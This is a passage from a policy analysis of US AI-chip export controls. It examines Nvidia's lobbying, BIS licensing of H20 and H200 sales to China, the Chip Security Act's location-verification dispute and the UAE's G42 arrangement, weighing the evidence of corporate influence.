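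CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* makes a graver allegation, based on accounts from four anonymous sources. One source said BIS had 50 or 60 investigations of other companies involving Nvidia chips, and that these were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. One source said Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day. A spokesman for Lutnick called any claim that he interfered in cases "completely false". The sources also said frustrated investigators passed leads to the FBI, and cited the Super Micro case, which began at BIS and ended in criminal charges. The charges confirm that at least one lead was serious, but they don't show that BIS's leaders had blocked it. Call records and case files could settle much of this, and the Commerce Department's inspector general could ask for both.

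Jensen Huang has taken Nvidia's case directly to Trump. After he persuaded the President to allow freer chip exports, Teter's team negotiated the details with BIS and obtained licenses to formalize the agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *He Was Jensen Huang's 'Pit Bull' in D.C. Now He's Playing Defense*, a Wall Street Journal article. On this account, the President had settled the main question before the licensing officers saw the applications. The two men are unusually close. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) report in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* that Trump said he had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang in November 2026.

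### What the lobbying filings show

Nvidia spent $4.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $1.25 million, less than Anthropic's $1.97 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

The toolmaker Applied Materials has lobbied on a large scale for longer. Its spending rose from $1.91 million in 2022 to $1.99 million in 2023, $2.41 million in 2024 and $3.34 million in 2025, according to Applied Materials (2026). It spent $760,000 in the first quarter of 2026. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, has spent about $34.8 million since 2003, or roughly $1.5 million a year, according to Legis1. Trade associations such as SIA file their own reports.

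These sums are small compared with the sales at stake. Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. At that rate, its lobbying budget for 2025 equals about four and a half hours of these sales.

The filings don't show how much of the money went to export controls, because a filer reports one total per quarter and a list of issues without dividing the total among them. A company that reports $1 million and ten issues could have spent $20,000 of it on export controls, or $900,000. Applied Materials' report for early 2026 lists a bill on chipmaking tools alongside taxes, immigration and science education, according to Quiver Quantitative. Congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing*, a semiconductor lobbying report, puts the Entity List and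 export licenses in the same entry as tariffs and supply chains.

Politicians sometimes treat a company's total lobbying spending as if it all went toward one bill. At a December 2026 hearing, Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's bill, the GAIN AI Act. That is roughly what Nvidia spent on all its federal lobbying in 2025. Its report for the last quarter of that year also lists quantum computing, energy and workforce development, according to Quiver Quantitative.

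Companies also don't have to state in the reports which side they are on. Both Nvidia and Anthropic lobbied on export controls in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Anthropic favors tighter controls on chips, so adding the two companies' spending together would combine opposing campaigns.

Many contacts never appear in lobbying reports. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 counts negotiations over a license as lobbying only when the company approaches senior or politically appointed officials. Contacts with career licensing officers generally do not count. Simple requests for the status of an application do not count either, so a lawyer can call a former colleague at BIS to ask where a file is without reporting it. When a contact does count, the report names the agency but not the official.

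### Why officials listen, and the risk in it

BIS needs companies' knowledge. A chipmaker can tell officials that a proposed threshold would cover gaming cards, or that a condition depends on records its distributors don't keep. The bureau relies more on such advice when it loses its own specialists. A former official compared the situation to trying to build "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists", according to The Wire China (2025). The article described the loss of expertise across the government as a golden opportunity for companies like Nvidia.

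Companies also have a serious security argument. Huang and other executives say exports keep foreign customers dependent on American technology and pay for research, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Refusing a sale can also help fund a rival such as Huawei.

The gains from a sale go to a few companies, while everyone shares the security cost. Suppose a sale earns a company $1 billion and creates an expected security cost of $3 billion for 340 million Americans. The company has good reason to hire lobbyists, but each American loses only about $9, too little to justify hiring anyone. The Defense, State and Energy departments are supposed to speak for the public, so any channel that bypasses them removes the main check on company lobbying.

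A company that knows its product well may also not know where it ends up. After lawmakers questioned Huang and Teter in December 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks said that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance. Huang told the Senate that the company has a team devoted to keeping its technology from bad actors.

### What would show influence

When a company asks for something and gets it, officials may simply have agreed with the company. Comparing similar applications from companies with different access would give better evidence of influence. Suppose exporters file 200 comparable applications for chip sales to Malaysia and call Kessler about half of them. BIS approves 80 of the 100 applications they called about and 60 of the other 100. The calls may have mattered, or the companies may have called only about their strongest cases. If the reviewing agencies had recommended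 approval equally often in both groups before any call, the second explanation would be much weaker.

Congress could try this with the yearly licensing report it receives under the 2025 law. It would also need call records, the agencies' recommendations and the date of each step.

A decision that changes soon after a meeting is weaker evidence of a company's influence, because officials may have learned something else in the meantime. Comparing drafts with the final rule can help, although a change between them may correct a real mistake that a company pointed out. A change is more telling if a company asked for it, the government's specialists opposed it, and no new facts had emerged. A Senate Banking Committee letter from July 2026 cites a Politico Pro report that Commerce had dropped tighter guidance on China for chipmakers. The discarded draft and the specialists' comments on it would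 reveal more about industry's influence than any lobbying report.

No published study appears to have tested whether lobbying or donations affect BIS licenses or the Entity List, and such a study would be difficult because license files are confidential. The closest is *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee, Megginson and colleagues, 2025), which examined about 7,000 applications by publicly traded companies for exemptions from the first Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods. The government approved about 15 percent of the applications. Companies that had contributed to Republican campaigns had roughly a one in five chance of approval, compared with roughly one in ten for companies that had contributed to Democratic campaigns.

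The difference between the parties is the most informative result, because giving to Democrats should not have lowered the odds if donations merely bought a chance to explain a good case or were a sign of a well-run company. The researchers conclude that officials rewarded supporters and punished opponents. Their study is observational, so an unmeasured difference between the two groups of donors could explain part of the gap.

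The finding applies only partly to export licenses. Both systems let officials grant valuable exceptions to particular companies, but a single trade office decided the tariff exemptions, while four departments can object to a license and appeal. The study is a reason to look for favoritism in licensing, especially where political appointees decide alone, but it does not show how much there is.

### The dispute over tracking chips

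Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 so the government could find out where exported AI chips end up. The original text gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

One way to verify a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes trusted "landmark" servers that send a signal to a chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Because nothing travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, would need at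 least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, but the missing reply is itself a warning.

Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that meeting the tracking requirement would take entirely new technology and that tracking would be easy to fool, according to former staffers cited by Semafor. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that backdoors and kill switches "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the bill would let the government locate chips but not disable them, so the objection to kill switches largely did not apply.

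In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could report which country a chip was in. SIA, to which Nvidia belongs, nevertheless described the bill's requirements in March 2026 as new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course meet the requirements, but that they never said so in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require many cloud companies outside the United States to use the software.

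SIA may have had a better case than Nvidia. It represents many companies, some of which may have had no such software, and a tool that honest customers install is easier to build than one that withstands a smuggler's tampering. But Nvidia's claim that the job required entirely new technology looks wrong. One former staffer said that a congressional committee spent six months countering what the company had told other offices. Others said that Nvidia expected most aides to lack the technical background to object. If so, the shortage of congressional aides who could check an engineering claim helped the company more than its lobbying budget did.

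The bill has also become more flexible. Companies could now comply through location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland, and Infobae adds that inspections and sworn statements would count. The change brought the bill closer to the industry's position, though the public record does not show who asked for it. It may matter little in practice, because Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that the signal method was also the cheapest.

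### The dispute over chipmaking tools

The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. After a period of negotiation, it would direct the administration to impose the controls on foreign companies itself. Supporters argue that China would then struggle to make AI chips to rival Nvidia's, so the act might help chipmakers while costing toolmakers money. The Dutch toolmaker ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

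The bill could help or hurt American toolmakers. It would hold their Dutch and Japanese rivals to tighter limits, so those rivals couldn't simply take the sales that American companies must refuse. But it might also push Chinese customers to develop their own tools sooner. Applied Materials' lobbying report lists the bill without taking a position, so readers can't tell from it which effect the company expects. Parts of the industry had already raised concerns about limits on tools by the time a House committee approved a group of export control bills in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026).

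The clearest change to the bill is that it no longer bans servicing restricted tools, as an earlier version would have. The version that congressional leaders accepted in December 2026 allows servicing with US permission. ASML's scanners, which print circuit patterns on silicon, need regular maintenance, so a ban would gradually reduce what China can make with machines it already owns.

Eastland calls this a small win for the toolmakers. How much they gain depends on how many of these requests the government approves, and they would now make their case to licensing officials instead of Congress. The change is weak evidence of corporate influence because the Dutch and Japanese governments had their own reasons to want it.

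### The easing for G42

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, the country's main AI company. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, another Wall Street Journal article, carried by Hindustan Times. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale.

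In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members are mostly close US allies. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows the Emirati government and approved companies to receive advanced AI chips without a license. G42 has this status until April 6, 2027. By then it must either become a US company, as Emirati officials have indicated it will, or apply to BIS to keep the status. BIS also said it "intends to favorably review" applications to send chips to the UAE that involve MGX, an Emirati AI investor. The general restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply.

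House Democrats had already asked the Commerce Department's inspector general in February to investigate an earlier decision to approve 500,000 chips for the UAE (House Oversight Democrats, 2026). At a July hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the new arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Senator Warren noted in an August letter that the UAE is the only country in the group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The administration also ignored warnings from career staff at Commerce, according to three former officials and two other people cited in Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*.

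The administration denies any conflict of interest. It defends the World Liberty sale by saying that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Kessler testified that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with members of the Trump family or World Liberty executives, and called the policy "one of the most significant achievements of the administration". In the rule, BIS cites the UAE's help in the war with Iran, investment in the United States and export controls.

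The timing fits both explanations. The investment came before the rule, but so did the war, in which the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran. Emirati officials had sought the chips since the Biden administration and were received more favorably once the war began. Chips also flowed slowly for a long time after the investment. Commerce authorized 35,000 advanced processors for G42 and a Saudi company only in November 2025, although G42 had sought 100,000 a year, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). If the investment had simply bought the decision, G42 would probably not have waited 18 months.

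But some of the administration's answers are incomplete. A trust run by Trump's children does not remove his financial interest, and Kessler's denial covers only his own conversations. The war explains why the United States would reward the UAE, but not why the reward was computing power or why the UAE apparently made no new security commitments in return. No public evidence shows that the investment caused the decision. The best evidence on whether it did would be the staff warnings, the drafts of the rule and any objections from State, Defense and Energy. Warren has asked Commerce for some of this material.

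### When companies lose

In December 2025 Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill. The act would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) credits Nvidia's lobbying, but the White House also opposed the measure, so it is hard to know how much difference the lobbying made.

A year later the outcome was different. In July 2026 Nvidia warned that proposed limits on chip exports to Southeast Asia could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, but the government imposed them in November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. In early December congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip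 Security Act, the Match Act and a tougher successor to the GAIN AI Act to the defense bill, which Congress still had to pass. The scandal probably explains the reversal. A smaller lobbying budget doesn't, since Nvidia's lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026 was almost exactly its quarterly average for 2025.

The licensing backlog is a broader defeat for industry. SIA complained to Commerce that the delays "undermine U.S. competitiveness", and an industry that controlled BIS would hardly have tolerated them. But the backlog hurts some companies more than others. If Kessler does release applications when companies call him, each extra month of waiting makes a call more valuable, and a large chipmaker is much more likely to get through than a small sensor maker.

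## The decisions on selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China

Between April and December 2025, the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, agreed to license them again, and then cleared the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). These decisions are the best available test of industry's influence on export licensing, because a House committee has published records of the resulting licenses and questioned Nvidia's executives about the negotiations.

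### The H20 from April to September 2025

By early April 2025, officials had spent months preparing to restrict the H20, the most advanced AI chip Nvidia could legally sell to China. On April 4, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. It is unclear whether he spoke to Trump there. After the dinner, the White House put the plan on hold, according to KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025), an NPR story that relies on unnamed sources. One source said the change came after Nvidia promised new investment in American data centers.

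Another source told NPR that the restriction was late partly because BIS lacked staff. Chinese companies stockpiled in the meantime, reportedly buying $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025. If the source is right, this is a rare case in which a BIS staff shortage did visible harm.

Nvidia's reprieve ended later in April when the government imposed the license requirement, and the company wrote off $5.5 billion of inventory, according to Dataconomy.

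In July, days after meeting Trump, Huang announced on a visit to China that the sales could resume. Nvidia was still applying for licences, but said the US government had assured it that they "will be granted". AMD received a similar message about its MI308 chip. Asia Financial's *China Scrambles for Nvidia's H20 Chips as Trump 'Reverses' Curbs* notes that China was relaxing its controls on rare earth exports at the time.

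Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, objected that the H20 far outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, especially in memory speed. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, he wanted to replace fixed performance limits with a moving limit just ahead of the best chip China could make in volume.

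In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales in exchange for the licenses, according to The Republic. Liza Tobin, who worked on China policy in the White House under both Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that Washington had given Beijing the means to overcome its "biggest constraint in the AI race".

In mid-September, Beijing reportedly told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s, and customs officers began inspecting Nvidia shipments at major ports, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*.

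### The clearance of the H200

Trump's team was discussing H200 sales to China by November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Floats Idea of Selling Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (2025). Huang talked to Trump about export controls on December 3, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25 percent charge. Other American chipmakers could get the same terms, according to Albergotti's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2025). Trump had earlier considered allowing a weaker version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, but backed away.

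Commerce sent the license applications to Defense, Energy and State for review after this announcement. An official told Reuters that the review would be thorough and "not some perfunctory box we are checking", according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. The departments could still argue about buyers, quantities and conditions, but the President makes the final decision on any disputed license, and he had already said publicly that the sales would go ahead.

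### The January 2026 rule

BIS wrote the decision into its regulations on January 13, 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips bound for China or Macau. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), a chip qualifies for this review if it was already on sale in the United States that day, has a TPP below 21,000, and has a memory bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

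These limits closely fit the two chips the rule names. According to AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, far above the limit. BIS seems to have set the limits just above the chips the President wanted to allow, rather than at a level of computing power it had independently judged to be safe.

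Under Trump's announcement, the H200 would be exportable but the older and weaker H100 and A100 would not, as Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025) pointed out. The rule also appears to have removed this oddity, since both older chips have specifications below the new limits.

To qualify for the rule's easier standard, an exporter must show that American customers will still have an adequate supply, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) adds that the buyer may not use the chips for military purposes and that China may not import more than 50 percent of the volume sold to US customers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License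 Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) warned exporters that just collecting the information for an application would be costly.

The volume limit rises with American sales, so it could be generous or strict. If US customers buy 1 million of the chips, 500,000 may go to China. Nvidia and AMD eventually asked to send 3.4 million, which would have required US sales of about 6.8 million.

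The ban on military use is much harder to check. A military laboratory can use an H200 without owning one by renting computing time from a Chinese cloud company that bought the chip lawfully. The ban therefore depends on how well the buyer screens its customers, and the exact wording of the screening requirement became the main point of dispute over the licenses.

### A charge on exports collected as an import tariff

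The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids fees for export licenses. The administration avoided both prohibitions, at least formally, by taxing the chips when they entered the United States. On January 14, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on them under Section 232, which permits tariffs on imports that threaten national security.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip sold to a Chinese customer would not normally pass through the United States. The testing requirement brings it there, and the government collects the tariff on arrival. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research, repairs, startups and many other domestic uses. The tariff on a $30,000 H200 would be zero if the chip were going to a data center in Texas, but $7,500 if it were going to a laboratory for testing before export to Shanghai.

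Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says the tariff was a deliberate workaround. His statement, published in The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, describes closed-door testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. According to Meeks, Trump personally negotiated the government's share with Huang, Teter warned Nvidia that there was no legal or constitutional way simply to hand over its profits, and the administration then came up with the tariff. Meeks is a political opponent summarizing a private session, but the sequence of events supports him, because the share of revenue agreed in August had become a tariff by January.

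The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines whether the tariff is lawful. Section 232 lets the President "adjust the imports" of a product, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court observed that the section authorizes duties. But a tariff meant to raise money from sales to China might not adjust imports. Defenders of the tariff can answer that it might apply to some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making the chips in the United States.

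ECRA bans any fee charged "in connection with" a license application. These words arguably include a charge that the government imposes under a different law, though no court appears to have interpreted them. The tariff came a day after BIS announced the licensing rule and covers the same products, so it is hard to treat the two as unconnected.

The tariff's constitutionality depends on whether it is in effect a tax on exports. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and insurance for exports because they burdened exporting itself. It has upheld general taxes that exporters pay like everyone else, such as a tax on corporate income. The H200 tariff looks more like the taxes the Court struck down, because its exemptions leave little to tax except chips on their way abroad. The government could reply that the tariff taxes an import before any export has taken place. A court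 might also have to decide whether the Constitution's ban on taxing articles exported "from any State" covers a Taiwanese chip that enters the country only for testing.

The objections seem stronger than the defense, mainly because of the exemptions. But the question may never reach a court. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious companies to challenge the tariff because they owe it, and they might lose the licenses if they won.

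### Bargaining over the license terms

By late January 2026 the US government had said it would approve Nvidia's sale of chips to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but Nvidia had not accepted the conditions (Freifeld, 2026, *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*). The main obstacle was a "know your customer" requirement meant to keep the chips from China's military.

According to Freedom Bunker, Semafor obtained an account of a January call between Teter and more than a dozen officials working on the terms. Teter said he had discussed the issue with Trump and Huang, and that the President "wants this to go fast". The officials' draft required sellers to find out, before shipping, who a buyer's cloud customers were. Teter called this requirement a deal-killer. The draft also required vetting of anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia wanted to raise that threshold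 to tens of thousands, and to apply the conditions on what happens to chips at the end of their life only to chips already under export controls.

A higher threshold would have exempted very large purchases. With a threshold of 50,000, for example, a company could have bought 40,000 H200s without this vetting. Those chips would have a combined TPP of about 630 million, more than 50 times the computing power for Chinese customers that now triggers a license requirement for a data center abroad.

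Nvidia may have had practical reasons to object. A cloud company can have thousands of customers who come and go, and a chipmaker can't easily identify them all before delivery. But without knowing who its customers are, a buyer can't credibly promise that none of them works for the military. BIS replied that conditions often change in response to legitimate business concerns. The Hindustan Times reported that an Nvidia spokesman described Teter as "forthright" and said he engages in "respectful back-and-forth".

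Nvidia passed back to the government edits from its Chinese customers Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps also from Tencent and Baidu, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). According to the House committee's summary of Teter's testimony, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had asked him to present the customers' views on a call with the reviewing agencies. Commerce said the result was "a lengthy and robust set of licence conditions".

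The conditions were largely meant to restrict what those customers did with the chips, so their edits deserved unusual skepticism. It isn't clear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. Congress could ask for the first draft, the companies' edits and the final licenses, which together would show which companies got the changes they wanted.

Teter invoked the President, but quick approvals did not follow. David Peters, the head of Export Enforcement, testified on February 24 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In early March, officials were discussing a limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese company, and AMD's chips would count toward it, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). The limit was less than half of what Alibaba and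 ByteDance had each told Nvidia they wanted, as The Edge Singapore reported.

### What the released records show

On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the license data. ECRA normally keeps this data confidential, but the committee may release it if withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. The companies had asked to export 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026. By May 11, BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 chips, about 26 percent of the total, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Admin Cleared 879,868 Nvidia, AMD AI Chips For China* (2026). Washington had authorized only a small number by early March, so most of these approvals must have come in the following ten weeks.

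Four of the buyers are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The details in the table come from Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Treatment of the request | Joined the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Granted in full | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Cut from about 950,000 | June 2026 |
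| Baidu | 43,000 | Granted in full | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | Granted in full | June 2026 |
| All four | 272,000 | | |

The four companies' 272,000 chips are 31 percent of all those approved. But only Tencent, whose share is 17 percent, was on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon had added the other three in February 2026 and then withdrawn the list, so officials knew of its concerns. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) shows that Mast was calling Alibaba a Chinese military company in January, five months before the lasting designation. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own contracting and does not itself prohibit exports. Even so, Tencent's approval is hard to reconcile with the promise to keep the chips from China's military, unless the government had good reason to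 trust the conditions on the sales.

The 75,000-chip limit appears throughout the records. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. It also approved 75,000 AMD chips each for DiDi, a ride-hailing company, and for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. DiDi could also buy 24,780 Nvidia chips.

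These figures suggest that BIS applied the limit separately to each seller. Under the combined limit that officials had discussed in March, Tencent and ByteDance could have received at most 75,000 chips each, but each got approval for 150,000. DiDi's total of 99,780 would also have exceeded that limit. Officials may have changed their minds, or they may never have settled on the version that Bloomberg's sources described.

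Suppliers may have reduced some of the requests that were "granted in full" to fit the limit. Tencent's suppliers asked for exactly twice 75,000 chips, which would be a strange coincidence if they had not known about the limit. The request for Alibaba may still have reflected what the company wanted, and Alibaba alone accounts for about a third of the chips that BIS did not approve. The 26 percent is therefore a poor measure of how strict BIS was, for the same reason that a high approval rate does not show that it is lax.

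Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* reports that BIS said it had given Congress details of both approved and rejected applications, so BIS refused some of the remaining chips. Applications for the others may have been pending on May 11 or returned without a decision.

If every approved chip were an H200, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion, nearly 18 times the Diffusion Rule's cap for most countries. For China, that rule presumed that license applications would be denied. The approvals also cover more than four times as many chips as the 200,000 that Kessler expected Huawei to make in 2025.

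Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast calls fronts for smuggling. Freedom Bunker reports that New York Times reporters found empty offices at the companies' addresses and ownership ties to firms under US sanctions. Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales through them. If BIS did, the ordinary checks that a licensing officer makes on a buyer in the first nine days would have failed.

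### Approved chips and delivered chips

A sale that has been licensed may not have happened yet. The released records, which end in May, list the orders that Mathur describes as "not shipped". Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026, which would be 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Revenue from such sales was much lower in the previous quarter.

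CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story from November 2026, gives a much larger number. Two people familiar with the matter said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips in the preceding months. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so shipping any of the chips there should already have required a license.

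The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, several times the revenue that Nvidia has reported from selling H200s to China. Nvidia or its partners may still own many of the chips, in which case Nvidia would not yet have recorded the sales. Nvidia may have sold others to server makers outside China and counted the revenue there. The estimate may also be wrong, since it comes from two anonymous people. BIS could resolve the discrepancy by sending an officer to the warehouses, which would be one of its easier end-use checks.

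Beijing has limited the trade more tightly than Washington has. The Information reported in July that China might allow fewer than 200,000 H200s, less than a quarter of the number BIS had approved. Chinese officials wanted companies to use the chips for training AI models and to prefer domestic processors for running them. But demand for Nvidia's products remained strong. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules.

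On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones. Huang had resigned five days earlier over the Megaspeed affair and had not yet returned. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Nvidia as saying the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

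It is unclear how well those conditions worked. According to Meeks, Teter did not know of Nvidia inspecting any H200s after delivery to China. Khaleej Times cites a Reuters report that a US-blacklisted Chinese university with deep ties to the military bought H200s in October. The chips could have come through a licensed buyer or smugglers, and Nvidia would have trouble finding out which without inspections.

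### Why the administration approved the sales

Huang met Trump shortly before both the July reversal and the December clearance. According to The New Republic, Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia gave $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom before the H200 decision. Teter helped direct an industry lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million through the Semiconductor Industry Association, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*.

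But access did not always get Nvidia what it wanted. The government restricted the H20 within weeks of the Mar-a-Lago dinner, Trump kept Blackwell off the market, and BIS approved far fewer H200s than the companies had requested. Nvidia evidently didn't control the licensing process, but these setbacks are weak evidence of how much it influenced the main decision. The 879,868 chips should be compared with the number that China would have received under a presumption of denial, which was close to zero. Lobbying may well have changed the policy but had much less effect on the quantities negotiated afterward.

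**Slowing Chinese substitutes.** David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that selling American chips would discourage Huawei and others from trying to catch up. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reports a slightly different argument. A person familiar with the deliberations said Trump had concluded that the sales carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance.

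The second argument concerns how many chips Huawei can make. Huawei can match an Nvidia system by linking more of its own chips together, but it can't do this for every customer if it makes too few chips. Moolenaar made this point in a December letter, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He added that Huawei's recent gains relied on components it had obtained illegally from abroad, and that its next chip would probably be worse. If he was right, H200 sales would relieve a shortage that export controls had helped create.

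The partial approvals fit the effort to slow Huawei only moderately well. If the US government had mainly wanted to take Huawei's customers, it would not have refused more than 90 percent of Alibaba's request, since that would give Alibaba a reason to buy Chinese chips. Officials had considered flooding the market to overwhelm Huawei but did not do so. Still, 879,868 chips could have displaced a lot of Huawei's sales, and a compromise with officials worried about security would produce about this result. The plan's main weakness was that Beijing decides what Chinese companies may import, and it kept most of the chips out, partly to protect demand for domestic ones.

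The timing supports **trade bargaining** as an explanation most strongly for the H20, because Washington reversed its restriction in July 2025 as China eased its controls on rare earths. The H200 clearance came less than six weeks after the trade truce of October 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also seems to have thought of chip policy as part of trade bargaining. In November 2026 he warned that acting against suspected chip diversion "will start a trade war with China", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?*, which summarizes the report by Caputo and Curi.

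Yet Beijing had been discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips for months before the H200 decision, and it blocked most of the H200s afterward. The decision would therefore have been an odd concession to China, although Beijing may have valued the option to buy, or the precedent. The 75,000 limit is little help in judging whether officials were using licenses to bargain. The dates of individual approvals would be more useful, because a cluster of them around rounds of trade talks would suggest that they were.

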